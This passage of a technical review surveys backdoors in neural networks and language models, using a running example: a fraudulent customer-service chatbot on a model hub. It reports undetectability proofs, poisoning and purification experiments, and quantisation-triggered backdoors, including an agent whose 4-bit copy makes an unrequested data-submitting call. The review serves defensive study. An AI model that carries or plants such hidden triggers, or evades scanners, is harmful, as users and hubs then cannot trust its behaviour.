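Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy weights no longer come from a naturally occurring distribution. This matters because a hub doesn't have to accept every harmless model. If it had the original classifier, it could see that someone had added noise to some of the columns and ask why, or reject the upload. It would turn away a few harmless noisy models, but honest developers have little reason to publish those. The proof shows that a scanner can't distinguish noise from noise plus a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out a test that distinguishes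 both from ordinary trained weights.

### Nine sets of classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on three types of image classifier: a small convolutional network, a larger one (ResNet-18), and a vision transformer. They trained each type on three datasets, of everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs. For each of the nine combinations, they made ten backdoored models and ten with noise only, then ran three published detectors on them. The table gives the totals for all nine combinations.

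| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-only models flagged | Mean advantage over the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 31% | 17% | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage of 0.12 probably makes the detectors look better than they were. Advantage is an absolute value, so a combination in which Neural Cleanse flagged more clean models than backdoored ones still adds to its average. With only ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16 on average. FeatureRE flagged every model in some combinations and none in others. UNICORN may have detected a real difference, since it flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones.

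Measuring accuracy, a much simpler test, would have worked better. Adding noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered the accuracy of the two convolutional networks by between 5.9 and 9.1 points. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, the noise-only models averaged 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored models averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could tell most of them apart. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points, so this test would work less well on them.

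The accuracy test doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof is asymptotic. It shows that every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but it doesn't give the advantage for a layer of a given width. Choudhary and colleagues explain that calculating that advantage would require a more exact version of the planted clique conjecture. A hub also may not know what accuracy to expect, since an attacker can report the lower figure on the model card.

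The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. The argument that the attack can be hidden doesn't depend on images, but the attacker also needs a trigger that pushes the model's internal state along the secret direction. Choudhary and colleagues found theirs by making many tiny changes to pixels. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, which doesn't allow tiny changes because a token is either present or absent.

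### A backdoor that unlimited computing can't reveal

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks. The first layer of these networks must be a matrix A of random bell-curve numbers that training never changes, and it must turn n input numbers into a much smaller number m. The attacker picks a secret vector z, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and generates A so that Az is almost zero. Then for any input x:

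A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so it gives almost the same output for both.

A tester with unlimited computing power could find z, but this wouldn't prove tampering. There are 2ⁿ vectors of this kind, so when n is much larger than m, an honestly generated matrix almost certainly sends some of them nearly to zero too. The attacker's method favours matrices with more vectors that they send nearly to zero, but the number varies so little between matrices that the overall distribution hardly changes. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of these vectors, because finding one in a given matrix is as hard as solving the lattice problems behind the newest encryption standards.

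Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the total variation distance is at most √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues also found that a simple test, summing the squares of A's entries, nearly reaches this limit. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03.

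This is the strongest of the proofs, but it covers unusual networks and an unusual backdoor. It requires an untrained first layer, while developers normally train a language model's first layer. The later layers also have to keep different inputs apart, which rules out ReLU, a common component that turns every negative number into zero. The backdoor only gives two inputs similar internal descriptions. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothes, the network gave an altered picture of a boot almost the same internal description as the original. That might help someone get past a system that compares images, but it wouldn't let Larkspur's uploader choose what the model writes.

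### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues tried to avoid adding foreign structure to the model. A classifier that can tell ships from trucks must have a direction in its internal state that separates them. They strengthen the model's response along such a direction, then search for a small change to a picture of a ship that pushes the classification towards "truck". Training would have created the direction anyway, so they argue that a tester can't tell whether someone has strengthened it.

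The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with four datasets. The altered pictures fooled the backdoored models 85% to 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. But the same pictures often fooled the clean models too. In the vision transformer, the backdoor raised the success rate for getting cars classified as trucks only from 91% to 95%, but for one pair of blood cell types it raised the rate from 0% to 89%. Accuracy fell by as much as nine points in ResNet-18 but by one point or less in most of the vision transformers.

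Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their attack is undetectable but acknowledge that they have no full proof. The Sparse PCA proof needs a random secret direction, but theirs depends on which two classes the attacker picked, so a tester could estimate it. They also assume that the tester can't train clean models for comparison. This may be true of a customer who pays someone else to train a model, but a hub could easily train image classifiers of this size. DFBScanner trained 160 clean ones for this purpose.

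### What the proofs mean for language models

None of these constructions gives a white-box proof for a language model like Larkspur. Two earlier ones come closer. In one of them, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) showed how to plant undetectable backdoors in language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs do the same thing, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this method as far from practical. The proof also requires the clean models to contain scrambled programs, and ordinary language models don't contain them.

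Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, creating a backdoor that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to all the weights. But Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full undetectability, so a tester might still detect the backdoor.

A hub therefore can't conclude that scanning language models is hopeless. The missing proof is still little comfort, because Larkspur's uploader only has to get past the scanners the hub runs.

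### Why installing a rule means learning it

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In Larkspur's case, the label is the reply to each customer's message, with or without the fraudulent link.

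Let V(x) be 1 if the message x contains the special kind of order number and 0 if it doesn't. The argument goes as follows:

1. The attacker labels m messages according to V and trains a model on them.
2. The attack succeeds only if the model also behaves correctly on new messages, producing the fraud when V(x) = 1 and a normal answer when V(x) = 0.
3. Anyone can therefore predict V(x) by giving the model x and checking whether the fraud appears.
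4. So the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning V from m examples.
5. A defender who has m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good predictor.

The predictor's error rate is:

error = (share of triggers) × (rate of missed triggers) + (share of other inputs) × (rate of false activations)

If half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fails to fire on 5% of them and fires on 1% of the others, the defender's predictor is wrong on 3% of all inputs.

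The argument also limits the attacker. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install it, because successful training would be such a method. A signature check is a rule of this kind. An attacker who wants one in Larkspur has to write it into the weights directly, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Draguns and colleagues. A secret key doesn't help a poisoner, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

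Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models predicted it with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. Both rules used a secret, so secrecy alone didn't stop the defenders' models from predicting the first one.

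Kaneko then tried three published attacks designed to evade detectors. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender still learned each rule about as accurately as the attacker had installed it.

### The examples a hub doesn't have

Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples, including triggered ones. It concerns working out the rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. Kaneko states that access to the weights alone doesn't provide representative triggers, and expects defenders to get them by deliberately trying to break the model or by investigating after an incident.

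The redistributor can label any message by giving it to Larkspur and checking the reply for the fraud, provided it can recognise the fraud. Finding messages that contain the trigger is much harder. If the uploader used 200 poisoned conversations and one ordinary customer message in a million happens to contain the right kind of order number, the redistributor would have to run about 200 million messages to collect 200 triggered ones.

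Some defenders can find triggers by searching the model. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the same message. Kaneko used an existing search method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it did with perfect labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the exact response to look for, which the redistributor doesn't have.

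The proof also doesn't cover attackers who use anything besides labels, such as edited weights, manipulated random numbers or training inputs optimised to carry a secret. It may well apply if Larkspur's uploader is the small company that bought poisoned conversations, but if the uploader is a fraudster, the hub can't be sure the backdoor came from labels.

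## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. GrayShield deals with hidden data in a similar way, overwriting the low-order bits of every model without checking whether they contain anything. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, later looked for a comparable way to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there aren't any.

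### A program that corrects itself

The idea builds on a trick from the 1980s for getting correct answers out of a faulty program. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means that it keeps only the last two digits. It gets 15% of questions wrong, and the errors are scattered at random. Someone who wants to know 27 + 58 can't tell whether this is one of the questions P gets wrong. They can instead pick a random number, say 64, and ask P three other questions:

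1. What is 27 + 64? P answers 91.
2. What is 58 − 64? P answers 94, because −6 and 94 are the same modulo 100.
3. What is 91 + 94? P answers 85, the last two digits of 185.

The random number cancels out, so 85 is also the answer to 27 + 58. In symbols, with u for the random number:

corrected answer to x + y = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

Each call to P is wrong 15% of the time, so the chance that any of the three calls in a round is wrong is at most 3 × 15% = 45%. A single round may be less reliable than calling P directly on 27 + 58. But repeating the direct call always gives the same answer, while repeating the round with a new random number gives another chance of being right. The majority answer is wrong at most about 16% of the time after 101 rounds, and less than one time in a thousand after 1,001 rounds.

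This method works without anyone knowing which questions P gets wrong, but only because the errors are scattered. An attacker could make P fail whenever the first number is 27. That would affect only 1% of all additions, but the first call would then fail in every round. A defence against backdoors therefore needs questions that look like ordinary random inputs, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

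### Cleaning a whole model or a single answer

Goldwasser and colleagues define backdoors very broadly. Many different models can be equally accurate on ordinary inputs, and the attacker picks one that misbehaves on particular inputs. A secure mitigator cancels that choice. It can question the suspect model and draw correctly labelled examples of the task, and its output must be practically the same whoever supplied the model. For every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, it has to satisfy two conditions:

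distance(mitigator's output, output of a clean process) ≤ μ

Pr[error rate of the cleaned model is above ε₁] ≤ μ

The distance is the total variation distance between the two random processes, and the defender can make μ tiny by doing more work. The defender chooses the clean process, which must depend only on the task and not on the suspect model. Honest training from scratch would qualify. If the answers are numbers, a looser version of the definition only requires each cleaned answer to be within a set margin of the clean process's answer.

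This is a full guarantee, and it holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some answers may still be wrong, but the attacker has practically no influence over which ones. The proofs depend on the suspect model's accuracy, which the defender can check with some labelled examples. They also assume that the task has a particular mathematical form and that the attacker can't change the task. These assumptions are usually harder to check.

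A global mitigator produces a complete cleaned model, while a local mitigator produces a cleaned answer to a single input, which can take much less computation. A hub could release the cleaned model from a global mitigator, but a local mitigator has to run every time someone uses the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Which tasks the proofs cover

The proof for global mitigation covers certain yes-or-no rules. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, for instance one for each check on a loan application. Any rule is then a weighted sum of products of these numbers. A rule that rejects an application (−1) only if it fails both of the first two checks looks like this:

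rule = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

All other products have a weight of zero. The proof applies if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size (½ here), or if the task is very close to such a rule. Rules that depend on only a few inputs qualify, and so do shallow decision trees.

The mitigator first queries the suspect model, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find every product with a large weight. It then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples. The attacker provably can't change the list of products, because a model accurate enough to qualify can't shift any weight by more than τ/3. In the example, the four real weights remain at least 0.33 in size and all the others remain at or below 0.17, so the mitigator finds the same four products whoever supplied the model.

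The accuracy requirement is strict. In this example, the suspect model may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or 0.17%. Every combination of +1s and −1s must also be equally common, which is unlikely for real loan applications. In return, mitigation can take much less computation than training. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, a standard learning method takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 input variables. Mitigation time grows only as a fixed power of n.

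Local mitigation works when the right answer is a linear function of n inputs, such as a price calculated from n measurements. To correct the model's answer at one point, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates linearly to the original point. The mitigator repeats this several times and takes the median. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to pick the two points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. Most queries therefore fall far from the target, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the target and everything near it. Randomised smoothing, an older defence, queries points close to the target, so this attack defeats it.

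Extending a line magnifies the model's errors. To bring the cleaned answer within a margin δ of the clean one, the proof requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model's error must be at most 1/2,000 of the margin. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin. An improved version removes any systematic bias, provided that errors in the true labels are not malicious. For polynomials of degree up to d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on each line, and the magnification can reach roughly (nd²)^d.

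### Why no mitigator works for every task

Suppose someone labels every possible input by tossing a coin. One input's label gives no information about another's, so a mitigator can't use random questions to work out the label it needs. If it uses k labelled examples and asks the model q questions, it learns at most k + q labels. The defender could learn as much by discarding the model and collecting about 2(k + q) labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also draw on a more general theorem by Feldman (2009). If a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs, questioning even a perfectly honest model barely reduces the number of random examples the method needs.

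Mitigation can therefore beat retraining only if the defender knows something about the structure of the task. Both results treat the model as a black box, so they don't show whether reading the weights would help.

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) studied defenders who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this work as modelling defence as a game in which the attacker chooses the task and supplies a model that is almost always right. The defender must give the true answer for a randomly chosen input, without any correctly labelled examples. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win. Only some classes are, and one of the negative results uses the same kind of program obfuscation as the undetectability proof for language models.

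Larkspur partly resembles both games. The hub has the weights and no labelled data, as in Christiano and colleagues' game, but the fraudster picks the order number, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' game. Neither set of results covers a customer-service chatbot, because nobody has shown that good replies to customers follow the kind of formula the results require.

A home-made version of the trick would stop Larkspur's fraud. A program could replace the order number in each message with a random one, pass the message to Larkspur, and put the real number back into the reply. But someone would first have to suspect the order numbers, and users could still run Larkspur without the program.

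### What the practical methods change

Researchers have no proof for language models, so they alter the weights and measure the effect. The table lists the main methods and what each requires.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs besides the suspect model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by size | Sets the smallest weights to zero | Nothing | None |
| Low-rank compression | Keeps only the largest singular values of each matrix | Nothing | None |
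| Plain rounding to 4 bits | Moves every weight slightly | Nothing | None |
| Pruning by activity | Sets to zero the weights that matter least on ordinary text | Nothing | A small sample of ordinary text |
| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Nothing | Clean examples, often a few hundred |
| Merging or swapping | Averages weights with another model's, or replaces whole parts | A clean model with the same architecture | None for the merge itself |
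| Resetting shared channels | A few percent of the model's internal units | Six home-made backdoors | 500 examples for each home-made backdoor, and 200 for repairs |
| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | Potentially every weight | The attacker's goal | A few hundred examples |
| Subtracting a backdoor direction | Selected parts of ΔW | The trusted base and a collection of home-made backdoors | None for each new model, but public datasets for the collection |

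Small changes often fail to remove a backdoor because a model can store the same backdoor in many places. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) poisoned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 chat model, and then undid parts of the resulting weight change. The backdoor still worked after they restored all the attention matrices, but it stopped when they restored all the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time. Restoring the MLPs in fewer than 12 consecutive layers wasn't enough, and the backdoor survived even when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

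It is hard to remove a backdoor by replacing parts of the model with clean weights. Restoring 12 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers would also undo much of what the model learned from legitimate fine-tuning. If the defender also restored the attention matrices, restoring the MLPs in four to six layers was enough to remove the backdoor.

### Methods that need no data

A redistributor would like pruning or rounding to remove the backdoor, since both also make the model smaller. The next table shows how often the backdoor still worked after each defence. The Llama 2 columns come from Li and Kim and give averages over five attacks that make the model refuse harmless requests. The Llama 3.1 columns come from Iwahana and colleagues, whose backdoors make the model answer harmful requests.

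| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B, random string as trigger | Llama 3.1 8B, Shakespearean style as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 85% | 84% | 93% |
| Pruning by size | 66% | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 44% | 68% | 83% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 88% | 58% | 88% |
| CROW | 51% | 68% | 76% | 91% |
| Resetting shared channels | 7% | 26% | – | – |
| Dummy backdoor | – | – | 1% | 7% |

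Pruning and rounding left most of these backdoors working. Pruning the smallest weights also made Llama 2 7B a worse chatbot. A backdoored version's score fell from 3.5 to 2.8 on MT-Bench, a test in which an AI model grades answers out of ten. Neither method can target the backdoor, whose weights needn't be especially small or sensitive to rounding.

Wanda, a well-known method of pruning by activity, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on ordinary text and removes the weights with the lowest results. Defenders hope that the backdoor uses weights that are idle on ordinary text. In *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Wanda cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B only from 100% to 74%. In some tests on chat models, it made the backdoor more effective.

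Low-rank compression may be a particularly bad choice because it keeps only the largest singular values of ΔW, and a narrow rule tends to appear as one large singular value. If a defender applied it to Larkspur's ΔW, the fraud could easily survive while some of the customer-service training disappeared.

### Fine-tuning on clean data and merging

Fine-tuning on clean examples can leave a backdoor in place because the examples don't contain the trigger. The model already answers them well, so training makes only small corrections, none of which address its behavior when the trigger appears. When Li and Kim fine-tuned their models on 200 clean examples with ordinary settings, average attack success rose slightly for both sizes of Llama 2.

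Larger training steps weaken a backdoor more, but they also damage the rest of the model. CROW, a defence from 2025, fine-tunes a model so that its internal state changes smoothly from one layer to the next. Its published results came from training adapters with steps five to ten times the usual size. When Li and Kim used normal steps, CROW worked much less well. They also found that plain fine-tuning with CROW's large steps cut attack success considerably. Some of CROW's published success therefore came from the step size. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests on classifying emotions, fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 13%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 43%.

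*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same weakness in AI agents, which browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. In one scenario, a developer takes a base model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean examples of agents at work. The backdoor survived, and the agent still leaked confidential information when the trigger appeared. The same could happen to Larkspur if its uploader were honest but the public base model had a backdoor.

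Merging dilutes a backdoor with weights from another model:

merged weights = (1 − a) × suspect weights + a × clean weights

Using the trusted base as the clean model, with a = ½, halves every number in ΔW. That might make the fraud too weak to appear, but it also halves the customer-service training. Chen and colleagues tested LETHE, a defence that trains a small clean model to merge in and also adds relevant facts to the prompt. Across 20 combinations of attack and task on Llama 3 8B, the remaining attack success ranged from 0.3% to 86%.

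### Planting backdoors to remove one

In several newer methods, the defender plants backdoors of their own. The defender doesn't know what Larkspur's backdoor looks like inside the model, but can look for what the planted ones have in common.

Li and Kim begin by making six pairs of models from the suspect one. One model in each pair learns from clean examples plus a home-made backdoor, and the other learns from the clean examples alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves mostly the effect of the home-made backdoor, because whatever was already in the suspect model is in both. This is why the method needs no trusted base. It then scores each channel, or internal unit, of the MLPs:

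score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement in direction between pairs

The defender resets the highest-scoring channels to random values, then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage. In Llama 2 7B, where 3% of the channels were reset, the success rate of one backdoor that made the model insult its users fell from 59% to 2.5%. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.5 to 5.7, compared with 6.3 for the clean model, but fine-tuning alone achieved that too. In CodeLlama 7B, the success rate of a backdoor that inserted an unwanted line into programs fell from 67% to 2%.

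It is less certain why this works. Li and Kim argue that the channels where all six backdoors agree hold a general mechanism for linking triggers to behaviour. But when they ranked channels only by the size of the change, attack success fell just as far, from 100% to about 10%. Ranking by agreement alone left it at 77%. So the method may mainly be finding the channels that are easiest to poison.

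Iwahana and colleagues use a simpler defense, a dummy backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model to answer harmful requests whenever they contain the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse the same requests. The second step doesn't use the attacker's trigger, yet the attacker's backdoor mostly stops working too.

To see why, they measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal state and compared the directions of these shifts. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind, such as two random strings, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. Triggers of different kinds reached 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers for the same goal therefore seem to rely on much of the same internal mechanism, so disabling it for one disables it for the others. There may also be a simpler reason. The second step teaches the model to refuse harmful requests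 even when they come with odd text, which is exactly the behavior needed against this kind of backdoor.

The models stayed about as useful as before in most tests. The Llama models' MT-Bench scores rose slightly, while Mistral 7B's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. BEEAR, an earlier defence, reduced usefulness much more. It cut the random-string backdoor from 84% to 8%, but the model's score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

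Both methods depend on guessing what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a dummy backdoor that insults users barely helped against an attacker's backdoor that answers harmful requests. The channels Li and Kim found with insult backdoors also worked against insult backdoors with four other kinds of trigger, but they cut a backdoor that refuses requests only from 99% to 84%. Li and Kim got their best results when the backdoors they planted themselves matched the attack, so the "without prior knowledge" in their title is somewhat overstated.

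A redistributor that plants and removes dummy backdoors for insults and refusals in Larkspur may therefore leave the payment fraud backdoor untouched. It could instead plant many dummy backdoors with different goals, including a few kinds of fraud, and remove them together. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it, and they expect it to take more compute and perhaps make the model worse.

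### Subtracting a backdoor direction

Chen and colleagues' method, ProtoPurify, does most of its work before a suspect model arrives. The defender trains many pairs of clean and backdoored models from the same base and records the difference within each pair. Averaging these differences for each training dataset gives a set of typical backdoor directions, which Chen and colleagues call prototypes. A new upload then goes through four steps:

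1. Subtract the trusted base from the suspect model to get ΔW, and choose the prototype that points in the most similar direction.
2. Compare ΔW with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is usually low in the early layers and then jumps, and the method leaves every layer before the jump alone.
3. Split ΔW in the remaining layers into its singular components, and measure how strongly each component overlaps with the prototype.
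4. Shrink the components with unusually large overlaps by 90% to 100%, and leave the rest as they are.

For example, a component with a singular value of 15 would shrink to 1.5 or less. The four steps take five to ten minutes per model and involve no training, while methods that train each model typically take hundreds of minutes. A hub could reuse the prototypes for every upload with the same architecture.

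The abstract reports that attack success falls below 10% with less than a 3% loss of accuracy, but in 24 of the 40 classification tests attack success stayed above 10%, and the worst case was 33%. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase fell from 99% to 12% in the emotion test, but accuracy also dropped from 95% to 86%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes, since a classifier can pick the attacker's label by accident.

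ProtoPurify did better on chat models, even though its prototypes came from classification tasks. In six tests, attack success fell from 60–100% to 6–9%. This is surprising because the methods that plant insults and refusals transferred poorly from one goal to another. The trusted base may partly explain the result, since ProtoPurify only has to choose among the components of ΔW, where a backdoor often stands out anyway.

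Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and strengthens the backdoor in advance so that more of it survives. Strengthening it by half ruined the model, cutting its accuracy to 48%. Strengthening it by a fifth kept the model usable, but ProtoPurify still cut attack success to about 9% on one task and 11% on another. This attacker changed only the backdoor's strength. An attacker who instead spread the backdoor over many small components, or trained it to point away from the prototypes, might do better.

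Like any method that compares a model with a trusted base, ProtoPurify misses backdoors that the base already contains. It also slightly reduces the accuracy of models that had no backdoor, from 91.0% to 89.4% on one clean model and from 92.8% to 90.2% on another. If a hub cleaned every upload, a similar loss would fall mostly on honest developers' models.

### Removing a watermark by accident

Some developers plant a secret trigger and response in their models so that they can later prove ownership. A purification method can't distinguish this kind of watermark from any other backdoor, and removing it would harm an honest developer.

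*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove backdoors while keeping watermarks. The method teaches the suspect model harmless extra material and then makes it unlearn that material, which also disrupts earlier backdoors. The usual unlearning method, training the model to do badly on the extra material, removed the backdoors but destroyed the watermark. *BackFlush* instead uses a gentler method that rotates the model's internal representations of words. The paper reports that attack success falls to about 1% and that the watermark survives.

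BackFlush relies on clean training data throughout and on a clean reference model, although its subtitle calls it "knowledge-free". It first checks whether the suspect model learns a new backdoor more easily than the reference model does, and cleans the suspect model only if so. If a backdoored model passes this check, the defender releases it unchanged. The defender could skip the check and clean every model, but that would also alter the models that had no backdoor.

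If a cleaning method can spare a watermark, which is a secret trigger and response, an attacker may try to build a backdoor that it also spares. The redistributor can't safely rely on Larkspur's uploader to say which trigger is the watermark.

### Tests that need the trigger

The review by Abad and colleagues gives several reasons to distrust the results of purification tests. Most studies use tiny images, attackers who ignore the defence, and simple, visible triggers, such as a patch in the corner of a picture. Only about a fifth of the papers included tests on ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs. Papers almost never report running time or memory, and they report too little about how a defence affects a clean model. Abad and colleagues also found bias in how researchers choose a defence's settings.

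Choosing the settings is a serious problem for a hub. Li and Kim reset 3% of the channels in the smaller Llama 2 model but 8% in the larger one, and they say the best share varies with the model and the task. In Mistral 7B they also had to remove some attention heads, which are separate units within the attention part of a layer. When they cleaned an adapter for that model, removing two heads left attack success at 53%, and removing eight brought it down to 8%. They could see that two heads weren't enough because they had the trigger, but a hub without it couldn't tell that it needed to remove more.

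A fall in attack success is therefore evidence of how well a method works on the backdoors researchers tried. It can't guarantee that the method will work on Larkspur, because without the trigger the redistributor can't measure Larkspur's attack success before or after cleaning. Secure mitigation doesn't need this measurement because its proof covers every backdoor.

The redistributor could instead test its cleaning method by planting a backdoor in a copy of Larkspur, cleaning the copy, and trying the trigger. If the backdoor survived, the settings would be too weak. If it disappeared, the redistributor would know that the method can remove that kind of backdoor from that model. But even if cleaning removed a planted insult backdoor, a backdoor with another goal might remain, and the test would not reveal it. The refusal backdoor remained when Li and Kim reset channels found with insults.

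## Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

All the checks so far examine the weights that the uploader published. The redistributor plans to publish a 4-bit version of Larkspur, which will have different weights. An attacker can exploit this difference by building a model that behaves well until someone quantises it.

### Many models round to the same one

Quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest value on a coarse grid. In the simplest methods the grid is evenly spaced, with a step s:

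rounded weight = s × round(w ÷ s)

A 4-bit grid has at most 16 values. Under a common rule given in *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025), the step between values is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1. A single unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for the whole group.

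Suppose a tiny model adds up three weights and writes a fraudulent payment link if the total is above 0.25.

| Model | Weights | Total | Fraudulent link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.21 | No |
| B | 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Either one after quantisation | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | Yes |

Model A's rounding errors are individually small, but they all increase the total. An attacker can publish A, which passes every test for fraud, and wait for users to quantise it.

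Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. On an evenly spaced grid, a full-precision model rounds to a given quantised model if every weight satisfies:

rounded weight − s/2 ≤ w ≤ rounded weight + s/2

These ranges form a box with one dimension per weight, so Larkspur's box has seven billion dimensions. A model's outputs change continuously with its weights. If even one weight that affects the output can vary within its range, the box contains models that give different outputs but all quantise to the same model. In practice, many values round to the same one. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible bit patterns and a 4-bit weight has 16, so about 4,000 patterns share each rounded value on average.

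Testing Larkspur's published file therefore doesn't establish how the 4-bit copy behaves. The proof doesn't show whether an attacker can find a well-behaved model in the same box as a malicious one, but experiments have shown that this is possible.

In a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, quantisation is the trigger, so the target behaviour can appear in response to ordinary prompts. *AGENTQ* (2026) gives an example with an AI agent that can call outside functions. When a user asked for the return on a $1,000 deposit, the 16-bit model called the right calculator and stopped. The 4-bit copy also called a function that submits diagnostic data, which the user had not requested. The extra call occurred in all ten runs of the 4-bit copy and in none of the 16-bit model's. Because the model always chose the most likely next token, ten runs provide little more evidence than one, but the two copies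 clearly behaved differently.

### The attack on GGUF files

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show such backdoors in language models. Its attack worked on simple formats, where anyone can calculate exactly which weights round to which value. The most popular GGUF formats, k-quants, divide the weights into small blocks and search for the step size that gives each block the smallest rounding error. Moving one weight can change the step size for its whole block, so an attacker can't calculate exact limits for each weight.

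Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this complexity offers little protection, because an attacker needs only rough estimates of the limits. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format. They built a separate attacked model for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
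| Writes secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's in its answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote secure code more often than the original and scored almost the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. A hub that compared the two would probably have preferred the attacked model.

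An attack could also target nine GGUF formats at once with a single model. The share of secure code then fell to between 11% and 44%, depending on the format, and the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose to between 24% and 86%. In another experiment, an attacked version of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8% of harmful requests at full precision and 94% in Q4_K_M.

Egashira and colleagues point out that GGUF versions usually come from a third party who did not train the model. The redistributor in Larkspur's case could be honest and still activate the backdoor.

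The attack worked less well on two other 4-bit methods, HQQ and GPTQ. Models quantised with them still wrote much more insecure code, but they mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of answers. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer attack, which it describes as the first to work consistently on more sophisticated quantisers, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF among its targets.

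### From one format to another

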